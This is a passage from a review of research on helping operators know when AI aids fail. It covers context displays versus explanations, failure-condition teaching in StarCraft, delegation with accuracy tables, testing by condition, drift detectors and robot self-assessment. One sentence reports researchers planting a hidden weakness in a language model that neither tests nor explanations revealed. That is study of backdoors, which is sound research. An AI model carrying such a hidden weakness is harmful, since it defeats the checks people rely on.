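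On overreliance itself the two aids looked alike: final agreement with the computer's wrong verdicts fell towards 40% with either one.

The content of the aids matters too. A simple rule produced the explanations, and each one pointed to two or three charts already on the screen. When the computer was wrong, the explanation cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted its answer, so a volunteer who looked at them had a good chance of noticing the error. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets a person check the answer, and by that standard these explanations were close to the best case. A heat map from a neural network does not guarantee that a person can check the answer this way.

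The context groups had an advantage of their own, a second source of advice that was always right. After they judged the conditions, the computer showed them whether it rated the conditions safe or risky. If it rated them risky and then recommended landing, participants had reason to doubt the recommendation.

### Whether volunteers learned when the computer fails

Srivastava and Feigh also say that people who saw context were better at identifying the conditions in which the computer erred. This is the paper's most important claim for choosing between context and explanation, because it concerns operators' knowledge of where the computer fails. But the experiment did not measure that knowledge directly. The researchers recorded decisions, changes of mind, time, trust and workload. They did not ask volunteers to name the weather that caused the failures or to predict whether the computer's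 next answer would be right.

The claim goes back to the earlier experiments. In the first, reported in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2022), 90 volunteers worked with a computer that was always right. Before receiving its advice, people without context chose the same answer as the computer in 60% to 85% of rounds, and people with context did so in 80% to 95%. Afterwards, agreement averaged about 90% whether or not people had seen the context. Volunteers without context had changed their answers more often, which the paper calls over-reliance. But because the computer was always right, switching to its answer always corrected a mistake.

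Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with another 90 volunteers and the computer that was right 60% of the time. Context significantly reduced final agreement with its wrong verdicts, to around 40% (p = 0.0006). This is the strongest result in the series, because the researchers randomly assigned people to groups and measured overreliance directly. The journal version, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* (2024), goes further and says participants could pinpoint the limits of the computer's capabilities.

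But a person can reject bad advice without knowing when the adviser tends to give it. Someone who sees a storm over the landing site may abort because landing in a storm is dangerous, whatever she thinks of the computer. The researchers deliberately designed the computer's errors so that novices could detect them. Volunteers also had little chance to learn a pattern in the computer's failures, since they found out whether their decisions were correct only in six practice rounds, not in the ten that counted. The simplest reading is that context improved their own judgement of the landing.

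The volunteers' results support this reading. With only two options, a volunteer who knew exactly which weather made the computer fail could have been right every time by choosing the opposite of its verdict in that weather and following it otherwise. The volunteers with context were right about 80% of the time and still accepted about two in five of the computer's wrong verdicts, so they had found at most part of the error boundary.

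Seeing context changed people's reliance on the computer but did not change their stated trust much. The 2023 paper says that context calibrated trust accurately, but ratings of the computer's capability did not differ significantly between people who had seen context and people who had not (p = 0.48).

The remaining experiment in the series varied how the screens presented the context, from abstract summaries to overwhelming detail. Srivastava and Feigh report that performance and trust held up at every level, which suggests that the benefit does not depend on one particular display design, at least for this task.

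All these volunteers were novices, and a professional may already gather the relevant context unprompted. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared two kinds of system with 32 professional pilots who had to divert a flight. One recommends a course of action, and the other continuously supports the pilots' own decision-making. Continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and they decided faster when they had it together with recommendations. In their comments, the pilots also favoured help with gathering information quickly. Support for one's own assessment therefore seems useful to experts too, but the study compared it with recommendations, not with explanations of them.

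### Teaching players when a helper fails

In the Mars experiments, the volunteers had to guess when the computer failed. The CAMEL project (Causal Models to Explain Learning) aimed to use explanations to teach people when a system fails. It was part of an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes the project's final experiment, which used the strategy game StarCraft II.

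Players with 50 to 100 hours of experience defended a base with two squads of five marines against waves of three enemies. They could command both squads or hand one to an AI helper. Commanding both was hard enough to make a good helper useful. For each wave, players earned 20 points per surviving marine and up to 100 points for the condition of the supply depot.

The researchers then made the helpers fail in about a third of the waves. In certain situations, a helper would stop attacking and walk towards the enemy. One rule made the helper fail whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A player who understood this rule could take back control of the squad in time.

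Players got explanations between games, while reviewing a replay. The team recorded several hundred games and fitted a model that predicted the helper's actions from facts a person can grasp, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen. A program then searched for changes in those facts that would have changed the action, and put the result into a sentence. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a page in an online collection of explainable-AI tools, gives the example that the helper would have moved to a different square if there had been more than two enemies in the top half. The model predicted the helper's actions with more than 99% accuracy on data held back for testing, so the explanations matched its behaviour closely.

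Druce and colleagues compared how people played alone, with the helper before any explanation, and with the helper after it. After the explanations, players understood better when the helper would do well or badly, chose better moments to use it and scored higher. They found no significant improvement without explanations. They show the gains in charts but don't give scores or the number of players in the text, so it is hard to tell how large or certain the gains were. Practice may also have contributed, since the games with explanations came last.

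Besides deciding when to use the helper, some players who knew about the bottom left quarter positioned their own marines to draw enemies out of it, and the helper kept working. Similarly, a drone operator who knows that her software fails in fog can fly lower.

The explanations in CAMEL helped players by teaching them the conditions in which the helper failed. The researchers had written each failure into the helper as a rule, so players who learned why it stopped attacking also learned when it would fail. Usually the reason for a machine's behaviour doesn't reveal when it will fail. The drone software's label "tank", for example, had the same explanation whether it was right or wrong.

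One sentence of performance information could have stated the rule about odd numbers of marines. No group in the experiment got such a sentence, so the results cannot show whether the explanations worked better than a plain list of failure conditions would have. The players also got some performance information along with the explanations. The display included a graph of the helper's predictions of its own performance, and the researchers showed contrasting examples of good and bad play. In pilot tests, they had found it critical to set expectations about the helper's general abilities beforehand. *From Tools to Trusted Teammates*, an article by Charles River Analytics, the company that led the project, describes a similar purpose, which was to teach users through training when they can trust an AI.

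CAMEL's earlier study supports the idea that the content mattered more than the form. Adding explanations to a program that classified pictures of pedestrians raised the 22 participants' trust and acceptance, but did not make them better at predicting the program's answers.

Explanations could be useful for machines that nobody has tested thoroughly, because somebody has to discover the failure conditions before anyone can list them. Players in the StarCraft experiment worked out these conditions from explained replays, without being given a list. However, the explanations depended on several hundred recorded games, and a team with that many recordings could also have counted where the helper failed.

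### Explanations that players refused to believe

Druce and colleagues were struck by how inaccurate and persistent the players' mental models were. People learn from commercial games to expect computer-controlled characters to behave sensibly nearly all the time. After a few failures, some players called the helper terrible and did not want to use it again. Others treated it as a person and said it was "scared of the big enemies".

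Some players understood a correct explanation and still rejected it, because no human would fail in that way. The odd number of marines is an example, since it would not affect how a sensible person fights. The researchers made progress by having players read explanations aloud, reflect on them and compare clear cases of good and bad behaviour. There is time for this in training but not during an attack. The experiment does not show whether players would have also disbelieved a bare statement that the helper fails in such situations, or accepted it more readily because it gave no reason they could dispute.

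The team had a different problem in its first attempt to explain a game-playing program. The researchers trained a program to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. It played about as well as a person and seemed to dodge enemies cleverly, but they could not get sensible explanations of its moves. So they altered the game slightly, by removing enemies, marking parts of the board as already visited, or moving the player elsewhere. The program's scores fell sharply, even when the change should have made the game easier. The researchers concluded that it had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule that anyone could explain.

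The altered games still gave the researchers useful information, because they showed that the program did well on the standard board and badly on small variations of it. An operator could act on this without an explanation of individual moves. But the diagnosis that the program had memorised its moves is a general explanation of how it works, and an operator could use it to predict trouble on variations that nobody has tried. Such a general explanation may be worth more to an operator than a separate explanation of every action.

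### Accuracy by type of case

*Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to giving people a table of how often the machine is right in different circumstances. Neither the Mars series nor CAMEL provided such a table. The study had 240 online participants in the United States, and the task was to estimate whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from their age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. For each of 12 people, participants chose whether to make the estimate themselves or delegate it to a program, without seeing the program's answer.

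The experiment had four groups of 60 people. The first got no further information. The second saw how income varies with each attribute, such as the share of people with a doctorate who earn more than $50,000. The third saw the program's performance by type of case, as how often it was right for each attribute. The fourth saw both. Nobody got an explanation of the program's reasoning or learned during the task whether their choices had been right.

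| Information | Gain in correct results over no information | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Income by attribute | 1.7 percentage points | No |
| Program's accuracy by attribute | 2.5 percentage points | No |
| Both | 7.2 percentage points | Yes (p = 0.0026) |

The group with both kinds of information also did significantly better than either group with only one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the income figures helped people judge their own chances and the accuracy figures helped them judge the program's, and that good delegation requires both.

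This fits the decision rule for an operator who can make mistakes herself. Participants earned a five-pence bonus whenever the party they chose, the program or themselves, gave a correct result. Delegating saved no work, because everyone later had to estimate all 12 incomes anyway. The best policy was therefore to delegate whenever the program was more likely to be right than the participant, which requires knowing both probabilities. Participants with only the income figures delegated about 1.8 fewer of the 12 cases than those with only the accuracy figures, as though each group favoured the party it had just read about.

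The format may also have limited how much the accuracy figures helped. Each figure covered one attribute, but every case combined four. If the program were right about 85% of people with doctorates and 65% of people who work very long hours, a participant still wouldn't know how far to trust it about someone in both groups. Participants who got accuracy figures reported a higher mental load than those who got no information, whereas income figures alone did not raise it significantly.

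The 7.2-point gain could reflect better estimates as well as better delegation. A correct result could come from delegating a case that the program got right or from keeping a case and estimating it correctly, and income figures could help with the second. Spitzer and colleagues argue that people delegated more wisely, since the group with both kinds of information did not delegate significantly more cases than the group with none. That rules out the possibility that people simply handed more work to a program that was better than they were, but it doesn't rule out better estimates on the cases they kept.

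Spitzer and Holstein (2026), in *Believing vs. Achieving*, are more sceptical about information, although they appear to report the same experiment, with identical figures for the participants' sex, age and completion time. In their statistical model, none of the three information groups did significantly better than the group without information. The two papers conflict less than they seem to because their analyses differ. The first compares the groups' overall results, using tests that can detect only improvement. The second adjusts for how far people's ratings of themselves and the program on each case departed from their general ratings. Information may work partly by changing those ratings, and if so, the adjustment removes some of its benefit from the comparison. The first analysis is therefore the better guide to whether the information helped overall, although repeating the experiment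 with new participants would give more convincing evidence than either.

The 2026 paper also describes an "AI optimism" bias. Participants without information rated the program about 10 percentage points higher on individual cases than they had rated it in general before starting. Accuracy figures alone reduced this gap to 3 points, which could be due to chance, while income figures, alone or with accuracy figures, left a clear gap. Spitzer and Holstein take the gap as a sign that people overestimate the machine. However, the gap is between two of the participants' own ratings, made on different scales, and the groups' average ratings of individual cases, 68% to 75%, were below the program's 77% accuracy on test cases. The results suggest that accuracy figures made people's opinions more consistent, but do not show that those opinions became more accurate.

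### Separating the kinds of help

Each of the three main experiments left out or mixed up something that a direct comparison needs.

| Experiment | Knowledge of the task or situation | Performance information | Internal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and Feigh | Satellites, storms and entry angle | None by condition | One scripted sentence |
| Druce and colleagues | The game, visible to everyone | Graph of expected performance, examples of good and bad play | Statements of what would have changed an action |
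| Spitzer and colleagues | Income by attribute | Accuracy by attribute | None |

None of these experiments gave one group a statement of when the machine fails and another group only an explanation of its reasoning. The Mars landing task would suit such a test, because the value of the missing statement is easy to work out. Suppose a volunteer cannot read the charts and depends entirely on the computer, which fails exactly when there is a dust storm. With neither the statement nor a weather display, she follows the computer and is right 60% of the time. Having only one of the two leaves her at 60%, unless seeing a storm on the display makes her reconsider landing. With both, she can reverse the computer's verdict in storms and be right every time.

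An experiment that varied the display, the statement and the explanation independently would have eight groups. Unlike the existing series, it could show whether context works by improving people's own judgement or by telling them when to doubt the machine. All the help would have to come at the same point, either before or after the first decision, so that a change of mind meant the same thing in every group. Volunteers would also have to predict whether the machine would be right on new cases. Otherwise, researchers could only infer whether volunteers knew the error boundary from decisions that may have had other causes.

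No real test record covers every failure, so the statement would have an unfair advantage if it did. A fair trial would include a failure that the statement omits, such as a faulty altitude sensor in clear weather. Volunteers who had learned only about storms would probably accept the computer's mistake. Those who had learned how it uses altitude might notice that something was wrong, and the experiment would measure how often they did.

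## How a machine's performance limits are found

Before anyone can tell an operator that the drone's software does badly in fog, someone has to estimate how often the software is right in each condition. Most of these estimates come from testing, although some robots can also estimate their chances of succeeding at a particular task by simulating it first.

Cummings (2023), in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, argues that while engineers are still deciding what an AI system has to do, they should look for the conditions in which it breaks down, because its weaknesses create work for people. For example, the designers of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had chosen not to alert the safety driver when the vision system struggled to identify a possible threat. Cummings found no consensus in industry or government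 at the time on how to test such systems.

### Testing by condition

Testers need cases with known answers and recorded conditions. They group the cases by weather, site, sensor or type of object, and count the correct outputs in each group. The drone's maker might get these results (the figures are invented).

| Weather | Correct labels | Plausible range of true accuracy | Above the 80% threshold? |
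|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 190 of 200 | 91% to 98% | Yes |
| Haze | 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% | Unsettled |
| Fog | 4 of 20 | 6% to 44% | No |
| Snow | No trials | Unknown | Unknown |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. If the software's true accuracy in haze is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of exactly k correct labels in 20 is

C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 are correct. At a true accuracy of 68%, the software would get 18 or more right only about 2.5% of the time. At just under 99%, it would get 18 or fewer right equally rarely. Any accuracy between the two is reasonably compatible with the result.

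This range is too wide for the operator to decide whether to accept labels in haze. With the assembly-line payoffs, each accepted label would earn her an average of 3.8 cents at 99% accuracy and lose her 2.4 cents at 68%. Software that was right exactly 80% of the time would still get 18 or more labels right in about one such test in five. With 90 correct labels out of 100, the range would shrink to between 82% and 95%, all of it above the 80% threshold. A small test can still be enough when the machine does very badly, as in fog, where even the top of the range is far below 80%.

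Random sampling is a slow way to test rare conditions. If haze occurs in one flight in a hundred, testers who record flights at random need about 2,000 flights to get 20 in haze, so they do better to seek out hazy days. The trials also have to be separate events, because 20 video frames of one truck on one hazy morning are closer to a single trial than to 20.

Testing combinations of conditions takes many more trials. Four kinds of weather, three distances, day and night, and four types of vehicle make 96 groups, which need 1,920 trials for just 20 in each. If the software were right 90% of the time everywhere, about four of the 96 groups would still show an accuracy of 75% or less by chance. Testers therefore have to repeat the test on new cases before they warn operators about a group that looked weak, including any that a program found by searching through the errors.

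Mistakes in the answer key limit what a test can establish. Cummings cites a study of ten major datasets in which 3.4% of the labels were wrong on average. If a test set had that error rate, perfect software would appear to be right only 96.6% of the time. That hardly matters for a threshold of 80%, but it would make a test unreliable for judging whether software exceeds the 96% needed when its mistakes would have very serious consequences.

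Simulation makes it easier to test a machine in rare conditions, but only if the simulation is realistic. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a 2024 workshop, describes a project involving a spacecraft that grasps debris with a robotic arm. The engineers wrote 20 requirements, such as avoiding collisions and touching the target in the right place, and tested the system both in simulation and on a physical testbed. The limits of the real hardware caused problems for some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

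### Writing the operating domain

An operating domain is the set of conditions for which a machine was designed and tested. To define one from test results, engineers first choose an accuracy threshold based on the consequences of errors. They then include the conditions where the whole plausible range of accuracy lies above the threshold and exclude those where it lies below. In the drone example, they include clear weather and exclude fog. They also exclude haze and snow for now, because the ranges for those conditions cross the threshold. A good document records the reason for each exclusion, because an operator in fog should stop accepting the machine's labels, while nobody knows yet what she should do in snow.

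Showing that software meets a strict threshold takes many trials. Even if the software made no mistakes, it would need 91 trials before the lower end of the estimated range for its success rate passed 96%.

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, give an example of such a statement for an imaginary delivery truck that has to avoid a motorcycle gang. The truck can avoid the gang over a range of 80 km, with a load of 200 kg, at no more than 50 km/h, while the ground sensors that track the gang are at 0 to 30 °C. A dispatcher can check each number before sending the truck out, which makes this statement much more useful than their looser example, that the truck can carry heavy loads in hot, humid weather.

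A list of separate limits can include combinations of conditions that were never tested. For example, engineers might test the longest route with a light load and the heaviest load on a short route, but never the heaviest load on the longest route, which the list also covers. They need either some trials that combine extreme conditions or evidence that the conditions do not make each other worse.

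The document also goes out of date. Cummings points out that small software changes can have unexpected effects, and that the correct output for a given input can change as the world changes. A system working from old images might label a school as a weapons facility. An entry such as "reliable in clear weather" therefore describes only the version of the software that was tested, at the time it was tested.

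### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An operator can apply the map only to conditions she recognises, and she may not notice a slightly misaligned lens or a new type of camouflage. An out-of-distribution detector tries to catch such cases automatically by measuring how far each new input is from the training data. In a simple version, engineers describe every picture by a few numbers and record the average m and the typical spread s of each number in the training set. The score of a new picture is

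Σ ((x − m) / s)²

where x is the new picture's value and the sum runs over all the numbers. Suppose the training pictures have an average brightness of 120 with a spread of 20, and an average contrast of 50 with a spread of 10. A foggy picture with brightness 150 and contrast 20 scores 1.5² + 3² = 11.25. Real detectors often use hundreds of numbers from inside the neural network instead of brightness and contrast, and many also allow for the way the numbers vary together.

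Engineers still have to decide which scores should raise an alarm. They commonly score a fresh set of ordinary pictures and set the threshold at the value that 95% of them stay below, which might be about 6 in this example. The foggy picture then sets off the alarm, but so does one ordinary picture in 20. If only 2% of the pictures in use are unfamiliar and the detector catches 80% of them, about three alarms in four will be false.

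Even a correct alarm shows only that the picture is unusual. A tank on bright snow may get a high score even though its outline is clear and the software labels it correctly, while a truck with a turret-shaped tarpaulin on a sunny day may get a low score and the wrong label. To learn how alarms relate to accuracy, testers have to compare the software's results on flagged and unflagged pictures. This is again testing by condition, with the score as the condition.

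Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, measured the effect of unfamiliar data using eight collections of text, such as news and film reviews. Their software gave each text a set of possible labels, and they adjusted the sets on familiar data so that about 90% contained the right label, a percentage called coverage. They then tested the software on texts increasingly far from the centre of the training data. Coverage fell by 45 percentage points on one collection and by nine on another, and on some it held. They attribute the difference to how much the texts had really changed, so distance from the training data was a poor guide to the loss of coverage, which had to be measured directly.

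A detector can also compare whole batches of inputs. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell new messages from old ones. If it does no better than chance, it has found no difference between the two batches. They tested this method on messages from eleven Telegram channels about the war in Ukraine, where the main software predicted which messages people would forward most. Between January and May 2026, the measure of difference rose from 0.20 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and coverage fell from 93% to 82%. The comparison doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so an organisation can run it while the software is in use and retest the software when the inputs have changed.

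Measuring how unfamiliar an input is can reveal faults that don't show up in a machine's own confidence. In another experiment by Shakhovska and colleagues, one classifier read the text of Reddit posts and another used data about the author and community. The researchers then degraded the text. Weighting the two classifiers by their confidence gave an error rate of 45%, no better than a simple average, because the text classifier stayed confident. Also weighting them by how far each input had drifted lowered the error rate to 31%.

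### Simulating the task in advance

Test results describe groups of past cases. A robot that plans its route with a model of the world can also estimate its performance on the current task by simulating the plan many times. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) set out a way to turn such information into a report, based on the measures an expert designer would use to judge the system. Israelsen and colleagues develop the method and name five factors: the expected outcome, the quality of the planning, the quality of the robot's model of the world, the match with what the user wants, and past experience. They work out the first two in detail.

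For the expected outcome, somebody first has to set a minimum acceptable result, z\*. The robot simulates the task, and each run ends with a result z. Let U be the average amount by which the runs exceed z\*, counting zero for runs that fall short, and let D be the average shortfall, counting zero for runs that succeed. The score is

(U − D) / (U + D)

which runs from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when every run succeeds. (An optional setting makes the scale steeper around zero.)

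The formula works for any set of payoffs, including those for the drone's labels. Here z\* is 0, the value of doing the job oneself. In clear weather, accepting a label gains 4 cents 95% of the time and loses 16 cents otherwise, so U is 3.8, D is 0.8 and the score is 0.65. In fog, U is 0.8, D is 12.8 and the score is −0.88. The score is positive exactly when accepting a label is better on average than doing the job oneself, so an operator can use its sign to decide whether to accept, provided that z\* and the payoffs are her own.

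Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with the same score can differ in important ways. A task with a 75% chance of gaining 1 and a 25% chance of losing 1 scores 0.5, as does a task with a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 33. An operator who must not lose the robot would want to know which task she faces.

A low score can also have different causes. In the doughnut-truck example, 10,000 simulated runs of the best possible plan ended in capture slightly more often than in delivery, because the roads and starting positions made the task hard. In another example, every run ended badly because the planning program had not had time to finish. More computing time would help only the unfinished plan. The second factor, planning quality, distinguishes these causes by comparing the results of the robot's plan with those expected from a trusted planning program.

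Neither factor explains why the robot turned left at a junction. Israelsen and colleagues say that explanation methods are usually designed on the assumption that a machine can do its task, while self-assessment evaluates whether it can. The report is therefore information about performance, although the planning factor relies on knowledge of the robot's inner workings.

The method's weakness is that its forecasts come from the robot's own model. If the model leaves out ice, no simulated road is icy and the score is too high. Israelsen and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves because they lack the knowledge to see their mistakes. They recommend checking forecasts against real results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for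 failure. A robot that predicts 90% and succeeds nine times in ten gets 0.09. If it succeeds only five times in ten, it gets 0.41. This check requires real trials, so simulation cannot replace testing.

### Whether the reports helped operators

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had 155 online participants guide a simulated robot across a grid. Craters ended the task, and debris threw the robot off course when it drove itself. Participants saw only the robot's surroundings and the areas it had already explored. They could steer, let the robot drive, or abort. They started each task with 5 points and lost all 5 for failing, 3 for aborting, and 0.1 for each manual move.

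Before some groups of tasks, the robot ran 100 simulations and reported its confidence in reaching the goal as "very bad", "bad", "fair", "good" or "very good". Some participants got random reports instead. Everyone also did tasks without any report. Leaving aside the cost of manual moves, participants were better off aborting when the chance of success was below 40%, so a forecast for the particular map was useful.

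Participants failed significantly less often with accurate reports than with no reports (p < 0.0001), but they also aborted more often. The paper calls the effect moderate (Cramér's V = 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1), but the published test statistic corresponds to about 0.15, which most researchers would call small. The test also treats 904 tasks as independent although each person did several, so the evidence is weaker than the p value suggests.

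The robot's simulations included craters and debris that participants could not yet see, so participants could learn about the ground ahead, as well as the robot, from a report of "bad confidence". Conlon and colleagues suggest that people aborted more because they got a hint from the report of how hard the task was. The gain could therefore have come from better knowledge of the situation alone, as in the Mars landing experiments. The researchers left the random reports out of this test, so it also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from accurate content.

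Accurate reports raised ratings of the robot's capability and reliability only slightly, and neither rise was statistically significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.25). Both ratings were much higher when people were paired with a robot that drove well instead of erratically. People seem to have based their trust much more on what they saw the robot do than on what its reports predicted.

Israelsen and colleagues summarise a similar experiment in which 255 online participants looked at a map and decided whether to send out the doughnut truck. Participants earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if the gang caught the truck, and lost a little if they cancelled. Those who saw both the outcome score and the planning score, expressed in words, did significantly better than those who saw one or neither, and reported slightly more trust. The summary does not give the size of the improvement.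 Because these participants could see the whole map, the result is better evidence that a forecast helps people who can already see the situation.

### Updating the estimate during the task

A forecast of a robot's performance made before it sets out can become inaccurate if conditions change along the way. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes a robot that repeatedly compares its position with the one predicted by its simulations. Suppose the simulations predict that it will be 10 metres along the path after 20 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, but it has covered only 8 metres. The probability of being at least 2 metres off the prediction is about 5%, which gives a "surprise index" of 0.05. If the index falls below a chosen threshold, the robot runs new simulations from its current position and reports a new estimate.

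In simulated trials, the robot met rough ground after about 20 seconds and an unexpected wall after about 40. Its estimated chance of finishing on time should have dropped at the rough ground and fallen almost to zero at the wall. A more sensitive threshold kept the estimate closer to these values but took more computing time. The comparison took 0.003 seconds, but a new set of simulations took 46 seconds on average, which is long for a trip meant to last 60 seconds. The researchers did not count this time towards the trip. A real robot that slowed down on sandbags and stopped at a cardboard box produced the same pattern of surprise. The study shows that the alarm works, but not whether it helps other people, because the only operator was the first author, who steered the robot round an obstacle in a demonstration.

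Every planning program relies on assumptions. In *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, Gautam, Whiting and colleagues (2022) describe a robot that checks these assumptions as it works. In their example, a simulated robot uses an overhead camera to find its way through a maze to a charger. Small programs check conditions such as whether the picture is free of noise, whether obstacles are visible, whether the wheels turn at the expected speed and whether the map stays consistent.

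If all is well, the robot predicts its remaining time in seconds as

4 × (number of straight segments in the path) + 1.2 × (length of the path / top speed).

A path of five segments and 100 metres at 10 metres per second should take 20 + 12 = 32 seconds. The robot searches its records for the 15 past moments at which the checks gave the most similar results. Each record shows how much longer than predicted that trip took, and the robot multiplies the 32 seconds by the same ratio. A past trip that took one and a half times as long as predicted gives an estimate of 48 seconds for the current trip, and one that took three times as long gives 96. The predicted chance of success is the share of the 15 estimates that fall within the time limit, with more weight on the closest matches.

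The researchers ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes, varying camera noise, camera distortion, wheel speed and a tendency to drift sideways. Trips took longer when the checks failed more often, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. Using records from two mazes, the robot could distinguish likely successes from likely failures in the other two. Early in a trip, the checks predicted the outcome better than the robot's speed and progress to that point, but combining the checks with speed and progress gave the best predictions overall.

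The mazes were new to the robot, but its records already covered the four kinds of fault that occurred in them. A different fault would have no good match in the records. The robot was also known to depend on its camera being in the right place and pointing the right way, but a check for this was too difficult to write. The checks and the prediction program took more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with 1,100 for the programs that drove the robot. However, Gautam and colleagues found that the sensor checks alone gave good predictions with much less work. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023) added a program that estimates whether the robot's prediction of success is correct.

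The approach shows how engineers can use knowledge of a machine's inner workings to learn when it performs well or badly. An engineer who knows that the mapping program was designed for low-noise pictures can write a check for noise before anyone has seen noise cause a trip to fail. Trials then show how much noise affects performance. The operator needs only the result, though a message that the camera has become noisy would also tell her what to fix.

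Like any detector, these programs find only what they were designed to detect, as Israelsen and colleagues say of their own method. The two factors in that method also assume that the robot perceives its surroundings correctly. Because the drone's software only has to recognise vehicles, the same assumption would leave out most of what could go wrong with it.

### Checking predictions and explanations together

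Shakhovska and colleagues propose a broader kind of map called a competence envelope, the region of operating conditions in which a machine's predictions are reliable and the reasons behind them stay sound. Four kinds of stress define the conditions: drift in the inputs, scarce training data, tampering, and limited computing resources. They argue that prediction tests alone cannot establish this region, and they support the argument with a theorem.

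The proof uses a hidden input. Suppose the drone has an icing sensor that read zero on every test flight. Two versions of the software are identical, except that one gives the sensor a large weight. Zero multiplied by any weight is zero, so both versions produce the same output on every test, and their accuracy, coverage and confidence scores match exactly. When ice forms, the sensor reads 1, and the version with the large weight starts to mislabel vehicles. In a numerical example of this kind, one version was right 82% of the time in use and the other 41%. Someone who reads the weights can distinguish the two versions, which no calculation based on the original test results can do.

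The theorem holds for tests in which the hidden input never varies. Flying in icy conditions would expose the bad version without anyone inspecting its internals. The proof also shows that such pairs can exist, but not how common they are. Engineers who read the weights may find such a dependence, as the doctors who inspected the pneumonia model did, and can then test the condition and add it to the map.

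An explanation of a single output would not help the operator in the same way. On a day without ice, SHAP would attribute none of either version's label to the icing sensor, because the sensor's usual reading of zero does not affect the label. Similarly, when Shakhovska and colleagues planted a hidden weakness in a language model, neither prediction tests nor explanations of ordinary inputs revealed it.

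To measure the envelope, they required coverage of at least 88% and a stable explanation. For their simplest classifier, the explanation was the list of weights it gave to fragments of words. They compared it with the list from a reference version using

S = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two lists seen as directions in space. Identical patterns give 0, and they accepted values up to 0.20. On the Telegram messages, drift over the months reduced coverage but hardly affected S. Cutting the training set from 4,000 messages to 300 raised S from 0.13 to 0.33 but hardly affected coverage. The same thing happened with 36,642 Reddit posts about climate, and broadly with other types of classifier.

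They conclude that each measure detects a failure that the other misses. That is true of these two measures, but coverage is a lenient test of predictions. With 300 training messages, coverage was 91% although the software's best guess was right only 72% of the time. Since there were only two possible labels, the software must have given both for at least 19% of the messages. That is of little use to an operator who needs one answer, and she could have seen the problem from an ordinary accuracy figure, without any explanation of the software's reasoning. A changed pattern of weights is not necessarily an error either, since different words can support equally good predictions.

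The researchers had expected stresses to make each other worse, which matters for anyone who writes an operating domain from separate tests. They fitted the error rate with the formula

e + aσ + bρ + cσρ

where σ is the scarcity of training data, ρ is the share of wrong training labels, e is the error without either, and a positive c means that the two together do more damage than their separate effects added up. In two collections of text and one of medical records, c was close to zero, between −0.03 and 0.03, so the expected law failed. That is mildly encouraging, but scarce data and wrong labels are problems of training. The result does not show that fog and darkness, or a long route and a heavy load, simply add up.

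They also built a monitor that can be used without knowing the correct answers. It combines drift, changes in the explanation and the software's uncertainty about new inputs. Its readings broadly followed the rise in errors over time, with a rank correlation of 0.60 on Telegram and 0.90 on Reddit. These figures are based on a handful of months and years. Over five years, for example, 0.90 means that one pair of neighbouring years is in the wrong order. The monitor also helped identify messages that the software should leave for someone else to handle. When the software answered only the 70% of Telegram messages that the monitor rated safest, its error rate fell from 29% to 23%. On Reddit it fell from 32% to 27%.

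Other parts of the scheme are still proposals. Shakhovska and colleagues want every automated assessment to carry a certificate that records the current conditions, the guarantees that hold, and whether to accept the output or call a person. They also suggest switching to simpler models as conditions worsen and call for a public benchmark that combines several stresses. Their experiments measured only software and did not test how people make decisions when they receive such a certificate.

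The researchers' closest example to an operator's decision uses satellite radar data on 17 bridges near Kyiv that were cut off by fighting in 2022. A simple rule classed ten of them as damaged. For two of the ten, the images from before the fighting were too unreliable to judge the damage, so the researchers would send an engineer to look. They could use the quality of the data to decide which outputs to accept, without an explanation of how the rule worked. The example includes no inspection results for those two bridges, so it doesn't show whether the rule was wrong about them.

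## Documents, rules and training before the task

A drone operator flying in fog can use a table of test results only if she remembers how the software performed in fog. Somebody has to teach her the software's limits beforehand, with a document, a few rules, worked examples or practice. Designers call this onboarding. The methods differ in how fast people learn, how much they remember, and whether they end up too cautious or too confident.

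### What pathologists asked to know

In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI assistant's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know about the assistant's general strengths and limits, its point of view, and what its designers had optimised it for, not just the reasoning behind each prediction. They compared this with what they learn about a colleague whose second opinion they seek, such as the standards the colleague applies.

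When the pathologists asked about the software's point of view, they wanted to know who had graded the tissue samples it learned from, and whether it tended to grade cancer too severely or too mildly. They also asked what information it used, such as whether it had the patient's history. A doctor can predict some errors from the answers, since software without that history will miss whatever only the history reveals.

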